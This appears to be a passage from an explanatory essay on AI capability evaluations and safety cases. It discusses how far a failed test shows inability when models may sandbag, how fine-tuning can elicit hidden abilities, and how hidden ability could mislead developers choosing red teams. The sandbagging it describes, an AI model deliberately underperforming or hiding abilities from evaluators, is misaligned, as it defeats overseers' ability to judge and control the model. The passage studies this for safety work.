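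The case for inferring that a model lacks a capability because it failed a test is strongest for weak models. Balesni and colleagues point out that nobody needs to test whether GPT-2, an early text-only model, can process audio, because its design and training data rule it out. In less clear cases, an evaluator can consider the model's size, its training data and how similar models perform. Suppose this evidence suggests a 1% chance that the model has the capability. Even if half of capable models withhold it, a failed test would lower that chance to about 0.6%. A weak model is also less likely to be good at imitating an even weaker one. Hu and Frank's result is still a reason to avoid unnecessary task demands when testing a weak model.

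Fine-tuning makes a failed test better evidence that a stronger model lacks a capability. In the invented example, suppose that fine-tuning gets nine out of ten withholding models to cooperate, and that these also fail the test 10% of the time. Then 145 capable models and 1,000 incapable ones would fail, so a model that failed would have a 13% chance of being capable. This is close to the 11% from the probe that missed only a fifth of the capable models. Fine-tuning also doesn't require the evaluator to know what the hidden ability looks like in the activations.

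Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill instead of revealing one it already had, so if the model then passes a test, the evaluator may not know which happened. This matters less if the model still fails, because the training neither revealed the ability nor taught it. Such a failure gives a developer good grounds for claiming that the model lacks the ability when the training examples closely match the test and are good enough to teach the task. The evidence is weaker for tasks that take many steps or that no available demonstrator can do well.

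Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some of their template's claims could be false and that it doesn't guarantee safety. They also avoid numerical limits on risk because they don't think test results can yet support a reliable figure. They still expect writing out an imperfect argument to be useful, because it would show where people disagree. For example, two experts might agree that a model failed every hacking exercise but disagree about whether it performed as well as it could, and they could then look for evidence on that.

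Balesni and colleagues expect inability arguments to become harder to make as models learn to do more complex tasks and to sandbag. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers of much more dangerous systems could argue instead that their safeguards work or that the system won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Developers who rely on safeguards would still need elicitation, however. Balesni and colleagues say that developers would have to test the safeguards with a red team that is better at defeating them than the model is. If the model had hidden some of its ability, the developers could choose a red team that was too weak.
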